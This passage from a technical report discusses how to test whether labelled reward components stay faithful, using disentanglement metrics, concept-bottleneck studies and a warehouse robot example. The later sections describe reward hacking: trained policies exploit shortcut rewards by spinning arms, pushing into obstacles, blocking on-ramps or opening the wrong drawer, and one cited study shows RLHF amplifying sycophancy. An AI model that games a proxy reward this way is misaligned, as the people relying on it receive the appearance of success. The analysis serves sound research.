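Later comparisons also found that such measures give conflicting results. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) trained 36 versions of a model on each of two data sets and concluded that practitioners using different measures would have picked different versions. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found that most existing measures correlate weakly or negatively with the robustness score. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*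 (2026) still includes the score as the interventional measure in a core set of four measures.

Suter and colleagues estimate the score from recorded data by sorting factor values into bins. According to *Measuring Disentanglement*, even a perfect feature then scores below 1, because its factor still varies a little within each bin. A simulator mostly avoids this problem, since an engineer can set the power to exactly 60 watts in every run.

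Weighting by frequency is a bigger problem for reward components. Contact occurs in only 2% of the steps in the robot's training set, so faults that appear only during contact contribute 2% of EMPIDA. The engineer should give contact and no contact equal weight, or report them separately.

### Components that never react

A component that always outputs 0 has no off-target response, and its robustness score is undefined (0/0). A component that drops by 0.001 on contact and does not respond to anything else has a robustness score of 1 and an off-target share of 0%. Of these measures, only the on-target recovery, at 0.1%, shows that the second component is useless.

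*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this in *concept bottleneck models*, which are image classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "yellow crown", and then use those concepts to identify the object. These models classify photographs and do not score actions, but their many labelled outputs make them more like labelled reward components than a single-output reward model is.

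Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 images of birds, each showing a known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They recorded how often a model detected the new attribute (S⁺) and how often it left out the old one (S⁻). People scored 94.0% on S⁺ and 96.8% on S⁻.

One model, trained separately for each concept, had an S⁻ of 100%, higher than people's. But its S⁺ was 0.39%, so it almost never detected the new attribute. Its concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs was still 79.4%, which is possible when most attributes are absent from most birds. Another model reached 96.7% on ordinary photographs but detected only 40.8% of the new attributes. Bader and colleagues suspect that such models recognise the species and output the attributes that species usually has.

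The researchers used an image generator to draw each bird from scratch, so no unedited copy exists for comparison, and other details may differ from a typical blue jay. They filtered the images by software and by hand to limit these differences. In a simulator, the engineer has the unedited state and can measure the change directly.

### Three ways to disturb the input

Measured off-target responses also depend on how thoroughly someone searches for them. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept predictors use only the relevant part of an image, which they call the concept's local region. This is the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the concept. For "tail colour", it would be the pixels of the tail.

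Their three metrics disturb the rest of the image in different ways:

| Metric | Disturbance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Locality leakage | An adversarial search changes anything outside the local region | The largest change in the concept's output |
| Locality intervention | Another image from the data set, with the same true value for the concept, replaces the original | The largest difference between the two outputs |
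| Locality masking | A blank patch covers the concept's own region, or that of an unrelated concept | The average change in each case |

In symbols, locality leakage for an image x is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

where k is the number of concepts, g(x)ⱼ is the output for concept j, and x′ is any image that matches x inside the local region of that concept. Locality intervention has the same form, but x′ must come from the data set and share the true value of concept j.

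For the adversarial test, Raman and colleagues used artificial images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. All the models predicted every concept correctly, yet leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for models with seven layers. Changing the shape on the right could almost reverse a prediction about the shape on the left. Further tests suggested that the main cause was the network's depth, not its number of parameters.

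Realistic disturbances had much smaller effects. When the training data covered half of the possible concept combinations, locality intervention was 0.06 for artificial images and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday objects.

In masking tests on bird photographs, covering the relevant part changed the model's output by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict a tail's colour when a patch hid the tail, apparently by inferring it from the rest of the bird. For a newer type of model, covering an unrelated part changed the output by only 0.007, but covering the relevant part changed it by only 0.008, so the small unwanted response does not show that the model was selective.

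The choice of disturbance can reverse the conclusion about a model. On the artificial images, a seven-layer model changed by 0.500 under relevant masking and 0.052 under irrelevant masking, which suggests that it mostly used the right region. But its leakage was 1.000, the worst possible value.

All three tests have counterparts in the warehouse. An adversarial search would vary shelf positions, loads and lighting to find the lowest "collision" output possible without contact. Searching over simulator states is more constrained than searching over pixels, because it only produces scenes the simulator can render, and the engineer can reject impossible ones. Raman and colleagues tried to keep their altered images close to the originals and still found some with leakage near 1. Comparing logged steps with the same value of C corresponds to locality intervention, but many things differ between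 two steps, so the cause of a large difference is unclear. Masking the camera image is a distortion and has the same drawbacks as distortions in saliency maps.

### Scores that never touch the input

Raman and colleagues also computed two existing scores. The oracle impurity score measures how well a small network can predict one concept from the output for another, compared with predicting it from the other concept's true value. The niche impurity score does something similar for groups of outputs. Across models of different depths, the oracle score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche score between 0.41 and 0.47. Both ranges suggest clean outputs, but locality leakage varied widely among the same models. The two scores did not detect this variation because they compare recorded outputs with true concepts and never alter an image.

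Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found other problems with the oracle impurity score. It was well above zero even for models whose design rules out this kind of leakage, and it varied so much between repeated runs on the same model that it often could not rank two models. They propose measuring excess mutual information instead, which is how much more information an output carries about the final answer, or about the other concepts, than the true concept does. These scores were steadier and agreed better with what happened when a person corrected the model's concepts.

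Excess information still depends on the recorded data. In the warehouse robot's training set, knowing whether contact occurred already removes 88% of the uncertainty about whether the robot was fast. A "collision" component that reads only speed removes 100%, so the excess is 12 percentage points. If the log lacked the 20 steps on which contact and speed don't match, the excess would be zero. An engineer can use this score as a quick first check on logged data, but the edits are still needed when the score is low.

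### Current practice

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still judge concept bottleneck models mainly by accuracy. For models trained with labelled concepts, their benchmark, *CBM-Bench*, adds measures of whether each concept relies on the right part of the image, whether its output contains extra information about the final answer, and whether that output matches one true concept better than any other output does. *CBM-Bench* also measures how many concepts the final prediction needs and whether a concept picks out similar-looking regions in different images.

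Disturbing an image can introduce artefacts, so the tests used the bird images from *SUB* instead of the locality metrics of Raman and colleagues. Five of the six models had a concept accuracy of 95–96% on ordinary bird photographs. On the *SUB* images, all six detected only 28–34% of the new attributes and correctly left out the old one in only 50–61% of cases.

Alshami and colleagues check which parts of an image a model uses by applying attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, and calculating the fraction of the total attribution that falls inside the correct region. The result depends on the method. On the bird data, two related methods' rankings of the six models had a correlation of 0.54, but neither ranking correlated with a third method's (−0.03 in both cases). *reward-lens* (2026) reports a similar problem in two production reward models for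 language models, where linear attribution, which splits the score into contributions from parts of the network, did not predict which parts had a causal effect. Both results favour measuring responses to edits over inferring them from attributions.

Alshami and colleagues combine three of their measures into one "intervention risk", but they present it as a rough summary and report the parts separately. They recommend fixing any special weights before the evaluation. The same caution applies to a response matrix. Suppose an engineer scores each component as its recovery plus (100% minus its off-target share). A component with 100% recovery and a 40% off-target share then ties with one that has 60% recovery and no off-target response, even though the first raises false alarms and the second misses or understates collisions.

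### Averages and worst cases

In the worked example, changing the floor colour moves "collision" by 0.05 on average. The component might shift by 0.05 every time the floor goes from light to dark, which would hardly matter. Or it might stay the same for 19 of 20 colours and drop by 1.0 on the yellow floor of the loading bay.

The robustness score separates these two cases. Suppose contact occurs in half the states and the component is otherwise correct. The component that shifts slightly between light and dark floors scores 0.95. For the component that reacts to yellow, the average output without contact is −0.05, and a yellow floor moves the output 0.95 away from that average. With contact, the output is −1 on every floor, so the disagreement is 0. EMPIDA is therefore 0.475. The average output over all states is −0.525, and the largest deviation from that average is 0.525, so the score is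 1 − 0.475/0.525, or about 0.10.

On-target averages can hide the same kind of difference. An average response of 0.60 to contact may mean that the component penalizes every collision by 0.60, or that it penalizes 60% of collisions by 1.00 and the rest not at all. Rescaling would fix the first problem but not the second. A histogram of the individual changes distinguishes the two cases.

Worst cases grow with the number of edits. Even if a component doesn't respond at all, the highest of 20 noisy readings lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The engineer should repeat the worst edit several times with fresh noise, report the average of the repeats, and state how many edits the search covered. A high percentile, such as the change that only 5% of states exceed, varies less than the maximum and still shows the effect of the yellow floor if enough states include it.

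### Joint edits

Suppose dimming the lights or darkening the floor alone leaves "collision" at 0, but doing both lowers it to −0.8. A matrix of single edits doesn't show this fault, because both entries are 0. The fault appears in the interaction, calculated as in the test with a shelf and two speeds: (−0.8 − 0) − (0 − 0) = −0.8.

Ten on-off edits form 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 1,024 combinations in all. Testing a random sample of combinations takes fewer runs. If each edit is included with a probability of one half, any given pair occurs together in about 25 of 100 draws. When an output changes unexpectedly, the engineer can run a two-by-two test on a suspected pair, with neither edit, each edit alone, and both together. Every combination must leave the component's own factor unchanged, which the engineer can check with the factor function.

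The robustness score already includes joint changes, because G_J can stand for all the other factors at once. But Suter and colleagues warn that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of factors. Their estimates from recorded data usually work well with one to three factors in each group.

### Intervals

States from the same episode resemble one another. If the robot carries the same load down the same aisle for 50 steps, a component that misses a collision on one step will probably miss it on the next. Treating the steps as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are.

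Suppose the engineer edits 50 states from each of 40 episodes, and "collision" drops by 1 in 60% of the 2,000 states and doesn't change in the rest. If the states were independent, the 95% interval for the average response would be 0.58 to 0.62. With a correlation of 0.5 between states from the same episode, the 2,000 states provide about as much information as 78 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.49 to 0.71.

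The engineer doesn't need to know this correlation. A bootstrap that resamples whole episodes takes it into account:

1. Draw 40 episodes at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keep all the states of each, together with their edited copies.
2. Recompute the matrix, recovery and off-target share.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each number as its 95% interval.

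Resampling does not work for the worst case, because it can never produce a change larger than those already in the data. A simple bound on how often a fault occurs is more useful. If none of 40 independent episodes shows a fault, the fault may still occur in up to about 7% of episodes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 episodes without a fault.

The interval describes one trained network, so the engineer has to train several networks from different random seeds to draw conclusions about a training method. In the benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, one model's detection rate for new attributes averaged 33% over three seeds with a spread of 18 points, while the other five models had spreads of one to two points.

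### Thresholds

The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing any scores. With the tolerances from the claim sheet, "collision" must change by 0.90 to 1.10 on contact and by at most 0.10 when C stays the same. The component in the worked example fails on contact, power and the closer obstacle, and passes on floor colour. Further tests are needed to find out why it fails. "Energy" has a tolerance of 0.05 and passes in all four columns.

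These verdicts treat the averages as exact. If each average has an interval, a cell passes when its whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails when its whole interval lies outside. A cell with an off-target interval from 0.02 to 0.35 does neither, so the engineer needs more episodes. Passing every component whose off-target response is "not statistically significant" would be a mistake, because a test with few enough episodes would then pass almost anything. The engineer can set a separate limit for rare faults, such as allowing off-target changes above 0.5 in at most 1% of episodes.

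Parisini and colleagues apply a similar rule when they compare two models. They call one model leakier only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is statistically compatible. If one score is higher and the other lower, they call neither model leakier. An engineer can compare two versions of a component in the same way, using recovery and the off-target responses. If one version detects more collisions but also reacts more to nearby shelves, the choice depends on whether missed collisions or false reactions to shelves do more harm.

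Large matrices also produce false alarms. Ten components and 20 edits make 200 cells, and if each has a 5% chance of failing by accident, about ten will fail even if every label is correct. The engineer can rerun the failed cells on new episodes and reject a label only if the failure repeats.

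## Why a label can hold on training data and fail for a trained policy

If an engineer fills in a response matrix by editing states from the robot's log, the matrix describes the component on the kinds of steps it learned from. A policy trained on the reward favours high-reward steps, some of which may be rare in the log or missing from it. When a component relies on a shortcut, the policy can get more reward by reaching steps where the shortcut doesn't match the factor.

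### The same component at 98% and at 70%

In a new hypothetical log of 10,000 steps, contact and high speed agree 98% of the time. As before, the "collision" component depends only on speed. Engineers then train a policy on the full reward and record 10,000 of its steps.

| Kind of step | Component's output | Steps in the log | Steps under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no contact | 0 (right) | 9,300 | 7,000 |
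| Fast, contact | −1 (right) | 500 | 0 |
| Slow, contact | 0 (wrong) | 100 | 3,000 |
| Fast, no contact | −1 (wrong) | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 98% | 70% |

The component is the same network in both columns. Even 70% overstates its performance on the trained policy, because it outputs 0 on every step and misses all 3,000 collisions. A chart of its output labeled "collision" would show no collisions.

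The policy has a good reason to behave this way. Suppose a row of empty shelves on wheels blocks the direct route, and "progress" pays 5 points per metre. In 100 steps of 0.1 seconds at 0.5 metres per second, the robot can push straight through and get 5 metres closer, touching the shelves on 30 steps. Or it can drive round them and get 3 metres closer without contact. Leaving "energy" aside, the totals are:

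| Route | Progress | Total with a faithful "collision" | Total with the speed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 25 | −5 | 25 |
| Drive round | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Driving at 2 metres per second doesn't help, because each step then earns at most 1 point for progress and loses 1 point to the component. So the policy learns to push through slowly.

Training steers the policy away from driving fast in an empty aisle, because the component wrongly penalizes it. The component also fails to penalize slow collisions, which leaves their reward too high and steers the policy toward them. Since the policy doesn't sample errors at random, the error rate on the log is a poor guide to whether the label will hold for the trained policy.

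This could have happened without any change to the warehouse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) isolates the effect in small grid worlds whose training and test versions are identical. The agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived. But a policy can satisfy a reward for calm water by stopping anywhere, without going near the goal. Over five training runs per task, the results depended mainly on how often the learned reward settled on the wrong goal. A label may therefore fit one network's output but not that of another network trained in the same way.

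Hand-written terms can fail like this too. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to keep total commuting time low, but the reward uses average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed accompanies shorter commuting time. A policy trained on average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. The code computed average speed correctly throughout, but "traffic flow" would have been a misleading label for that term.

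### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem in simulated robot tasks. Each network had a single output for the whole reward, with no labelled components. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

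The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to simulate a person's preferences. They recorded 324 runs by an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, then compared every pair of runs, which gave 52,326 preferences. The network learned a reward r such that the probability of preferring run B to run A is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

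where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards added up over each run. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by the first policy | Learned reward earned by the second policy |
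|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, in each task, the learned reward gives a higher score to the policy that usually or often fails than to the one that succeeds. Poor policy training alone therefore can't explain the failures.

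More data helped some tasks more than others. As the number of preferences rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding but only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher, and it stayed near zero in Itch Scratching. HalfCheetah, a running task, was a partial exception. Under the rewards learned from the two larger data sets, the policy trained on the true reward scored about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the network receives that speed directly as an input.

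The failure in Reacher came from inputs irrelevant to the true reward. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. In the training data, high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned to reward it slightly. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it very fast, which turned a small reward per unit of speed into a large total. Removing all of these distractor inputs greatly improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing them raised test accuracy only slightly, so the problem was hard to detect from test accuracy.

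Removing distractors did not appear to help in Feeding, because the shortcut there used an input that did matter.

### The signed distance

The feeding robot should bring the spoon close to the mouth, whichever side it comes from. But in most training runs the spoon approached from the front, and the network learned to reward the signed difference in position instead of the absolute distance. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

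A simplified version with one dimension shows why the data did not expose this. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The correct reward is −|x| and the learned one is x. In front of the face the two are equal, since −|x| = x whenever x is negative. If a designer had used the learned function as a component labelled "distance to mouth", state edits would have given these results:

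| Edit to the spoon's position | Expected change | Change in the component |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 cm in front to 30 cm in front | +10 | +10 |
| From 30 cm in front to 10 cm in front | +20 | +20 |
| From 25 cm in front to 25 cm behind | 0 | +50 |
| From 25 cm behind to 35 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

An engineer could run thousands of edits like the first two and record an on-target recovery of 100% without finding the fault. Edits to the food, the lighting or the person's posture would not reveal it either, because the component responds to the right factor but in the wrong way. Only an edit that puts the spoon behind the head reveals the fault, and the training data contained few such positions.

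To keep that edit clean, the engineer has to change the arm's joint angles to match and reject positions inside the person's head.

Tien and colleagues used a saliency map made from the trained policy's own run to find the fault. The reward kept rising as the spoon moved backwards, whereas a correct reward would have started to fall once the spoon was behind the head. A state edit could have revealed the same fault before anyone trained a policy.

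### A better fit in the wrong place

The researchers also compared learned and true rewards directly with EPIC, a distance that is unaffected by differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as potential shaping. Its value depends on the set of states used for the comparison. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598), so an engineer who chose by fit to the log would have picked the network that was less accurate on the states the policy visited.

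Errors in the preference labels had a similar effect in Feeding. Compared with the reward learned from perfect labels, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training states but farther from it on the states visited during policy training.

Newer experiments show that robot rewards still pick up shortcuts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always has the same colour during training, and the test swaps the colours. A standard reward network for picking up the cube dropped from 98% accuracy to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. For pulling the cube, a network that received camera images dropped from 100% to 5%, so it relied almost entirely on colour. But for pushing, a network that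 received the cubes' sizes and colours as numbers still got 99% right after the swap.

Increasing the training data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons raised a standard network's accuracy on the swapped picking task only from 57% to 69%. The extra comparisons all had the same link between colour and size. These networks, like those in Feeding and Reacher, learned one reward for the whole task. But the colour swap is close to a state edit, and it exposed a fault that ordinary test pairs could not.

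### What a low training error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy's *regret*, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible one. Their results pull in two directions:

- If the training data gives every combination of state and action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret for any policy that is optimal under the learned reward.
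- For any fixed error above zero, however small, there are data distributions under which a learned reward with that error has an optimal policy with high regret.

To see why the second result holds, suppose a bad policy uses only state-action pairs that together make up 0.5% of the training data. A learned reward can match the true reward everywhere else and give the highest possible reward on those pairs. Its average error is then at most 0.5% of the reward's range, yet the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward. How low the error must be to prevent this therefore depends on the rarest pairs, and in a large state space the required error may be too small to reach in practice. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy.

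The second result shows that such a reward exists, but not that a network will learn it. The cube and feeding experiments are evidence that networks do learn rewards of this kind.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a related result for rewards that are linear in known features. The standard estimate converges to the true reward when error is measured along the directions that the comparisons cover. But in some cases, the policy that maximises the estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used. A cautious method that lowers its reward estimates for poorly represented actions approaches the best policy, provided the data covers the relevant actions.

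Laidlaw and colleagues give a bound that shows what coverage buys. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the substitute, π₀ the policy that produced the data and π the new policy. J is a policy's average reward per step, with later steps counting less, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward under π₀. If R and R̃ have a correlation of r > 0 under π₀, then

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

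where χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the old one's. The bound holds only if the new policy never uses a state-action pair that the old one never used.

The proof works for any two functions of state and action, so an engineer can apply it to a single component. In the warehouse log, the 98% accurate speed component has a correlation of only 0.82 with contact, because contact is rare. If the log and the policy differ only in how often each of the four kinds of step occurs, χ² is about 8.5. The average collision penalty is −0.06 per step in the log. The bound guarantees only that it will be no worse than −0.47 under the new policy, where the actual value is −0.30. Without the 100 slow collisions in the log, χ² would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

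### From whole rewards to components

These theorems don't settle whether a label is faithful, because regret depends on the total reward, which can be correct even when its components are wrong. A wrong component may also do no harm to the policy, either because its weight is small or because it still ranks outcomes well enough, as the grid-world reward that Michaud and colleagues tested did.

The arithmetic of averages still applies. If a component's average error on the log is ε, its average error on a kind of step that makes up a share p of the log can be as large as ε/p. In the warehouse log, ε is 0.02 and slow collisions make up 0.01 of the steps, so the limit is 2, twice the full penalty. The component can therefore miss every slow collision and still have an average error of 0.02.

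### Choosing the range of edits

A label is useful on a policy's chart only if the component matches it on the states the policy reaches. Before training, nobody knows which states those will be. The edits should therefore cover the states any policy could reach, not just those in the log.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same distinction for learning policies from fixed data. Some guarantees need data that covers every candidate policy, while cautious algorithms can work with data that covers one good policy. An engineer who tests labels before training needs the broader coverage. Testing only against one finished policy is risky for another reason. McKinney, Duan and colleagues warn in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can look fine with the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one from scratch.

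For each factor on the claim sheet, the engineer can base the test range on the limits of the machine and the simulator instead of the log. For the warehouse robot, the range extends to the top speed, the heaviest load and the strongest motor torque, and includes every part of the floor that the robot can drive on. Speeds of 10 metres per second are irrelevant if the robot cannot exceed 2. The log's percentiles can still set the standard size of an edit, but they should not limit the test range.

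Even when a component responds only slightly to an edited variable, it is worth testing that variable up to the largest value a policy could reach. Suppose an arm's "distance to target" component rises by 0.02 for each radian per second of joint speed. If joint speed varies by 3 radians per second in the log, the component changes by 0.06, which is within a tolerance of 0.10. But if the motors allow 50 radians per second, a policy can collect 1.0 per step by spinning the arm, as in Reacher.

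A combination of factors can be rare even when each factor is within its usual range. Slow driving was common in the log and contact was not unusual, but only 1% of steps had both. The engineer should therefore include edits that change several factors together, starting with factors that are correlated in the log. The engineer should also test both sides of any point where the expected response changes direction or stops, such as the mouth in the feeding task or the 5-newton threshold for contact.

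If the edits cover a wide range, some of the edited states will be unlike anything in the training data, and a component may fail on states that no policy would have reason to visit. An engineer can demand little of a reward if the demand must hold for every policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They prove that, over all randomised policies, this essentially requires one of the two rewards to be constant. The engineer should therefore record where each failure occurs as well as how large it is, and can use early runs of the policy to judge which failures matter.

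## Testing on the states that policies visit

Edits across the machine's whole range cover states that some policy might reach. Once engineers have a policy, they can record the states it visits and repeat the edits there.

The same edit can give different results on different states. Suppose a "collision" component drops to −1 only when contact and high speed occur together, and the engineer places a shelf just ahead of the robot. If the robot is moving fast in 80% of the logged starting states but in only 5% of the states a trained policy visits, the on-target recovery is 80% on the logged states and 5% on the policy's states.

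### A sampling plan

The engineer can take starting states from five places:

| Source of states | What the edits can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Faults on the kinds of steps the component learned from | No new rollouts, if the log holds full simulator states |
| Initial policy | Faults that training is likely to make more common | One set of rollouts before training |
| Checkpoints during training | When the component and its factor start to disagree | One set of rollouts per checkpoint |
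| Final policy | Whether the component's chart is right for the policy in use | One set of rollouts per trained policy |
| Policies trained on one component alone | Faults that the other components keep in check | At least one training run per component |

For each source, the engineer should compare the component with its factor function on the unedited steps, which shows how often a chart of the component would be wrong, and then use the edits to help explain the errors. Edit sizes and tolerances should stay the same across sources, so that any difference in the results comes from the states. Sampling a few states from each of many rollouts (complete runs of a policy) is more useful than sampling many states from a few rollouts.

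### When success and failure rise together

The best evidence for testing a reward on a policy's own rollouts comes from *CriticHack*, in which Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on learned rewards. Each reward model scores how well the robot carried out an instruction and has no named components, so its whole output can be treated as one component labelled "task success".

The main reward model was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Luo and colleagues gave it the instruction and eight camera frames from each rollout, and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward.

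In the drawer task, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed rollout is a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator's state determines the outcome, and the reward model never receives that state.

The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 practice rollouts per training run. The table gives the average changes in percentage points:

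| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's task-completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more runs on a second machine. Policies trained on the completion signal learned the task without opening the wrong drawer more often, so the extra failures came from the Robometer reward. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed these failures and concluded that Robometer training worked.

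The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot arm without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2% and the completion policies 10.0%. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose under both rewards, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal.

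### Why the accuracy score looked good

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's rollouts, but 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. The other 352 mostly achieved little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The weights are therefore 17% and 83%:

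0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Easy failures dominate the average. An engineer can avoid this by computing a separate AUROC for each kind of failure.

The researchers also changed the instruction while leaving the images alone. This changes the factor, because opening the upper drawer counts as success if the instruction asks for it. They rescored 3,584 rollouts from the initial policy and six trained ones:

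| Instruction | Mean score, middle drawer opened | Mean score, upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's scores distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not distinguish between drawers. When the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle one still scored higher. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. A label such as "drawer opened" would fit these results better than "task success".

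Robometer's training paired recordings of two different tasks and assigned zero progress to the one that did not match the instruction. A model can often tell such recordings apart without identifying which of several similar objects the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

A broad benchmark may not reveal a fault like this. Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot reward models and found that Robometer gave few failed executions a success-level score, even in sets made up of ineffective movements and broken constraints such as a wrong object or destination. General-purpose vision-language models detected dropped objects much more reliably than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Robometer was better than most at detecting misplaced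 objects but still missed at least half of them.

### Why training favours outcomes that score above average

Wrong-object failures did not need to score higher than successes to become more common. The reason follows from a standard model of reward training, in which the policy π maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the reward for a whole rollout and π₀ is the initial policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. A large β makes moving away expensive, so optimisation is weak. The best policy gives each rollout τ the probability

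π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Each rollout therefore keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Let p₀(c) be the initial share of rollouts with outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer. Adding up the new probabilities of those rollouts, and dividing by the total so that all shares sum to 1, gives

p_β(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

where E₀ is an average over the initial policy's rollouts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so

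p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + E₀[r | c]/β) / (1 + E₀[r]/β) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (E₀[r | c] − E₀[r])/β)

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for all rollouts, and less common if it is below.

In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. With β = 5, the share of successes rises from 17.2% to about 18.3% and the share of wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 14.9%. The share of the remaining failures falls, because their mean score was only about 0.18.

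Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the β used here.) Their exact formula for a yes-or-no behaviour also contains the factor p₀(1 − p₀), so a behaviour that the initial policy never shows cannot become more frequent in this model.

Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the mean. Suppose outcome A always scores 0.6, while outcome B scores 1.0 in a tenth of cases and 0.3 in the rest, for a mean of 0.37. Optimising with β = 1 makes A more common relative to B, but with β = 0.1 the few rollouts that score 1.0 dominate, and B becomes more common relative to A.

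Luo and colleagues observed this second pattern in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer the arm. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would at least have alerted the engineers.

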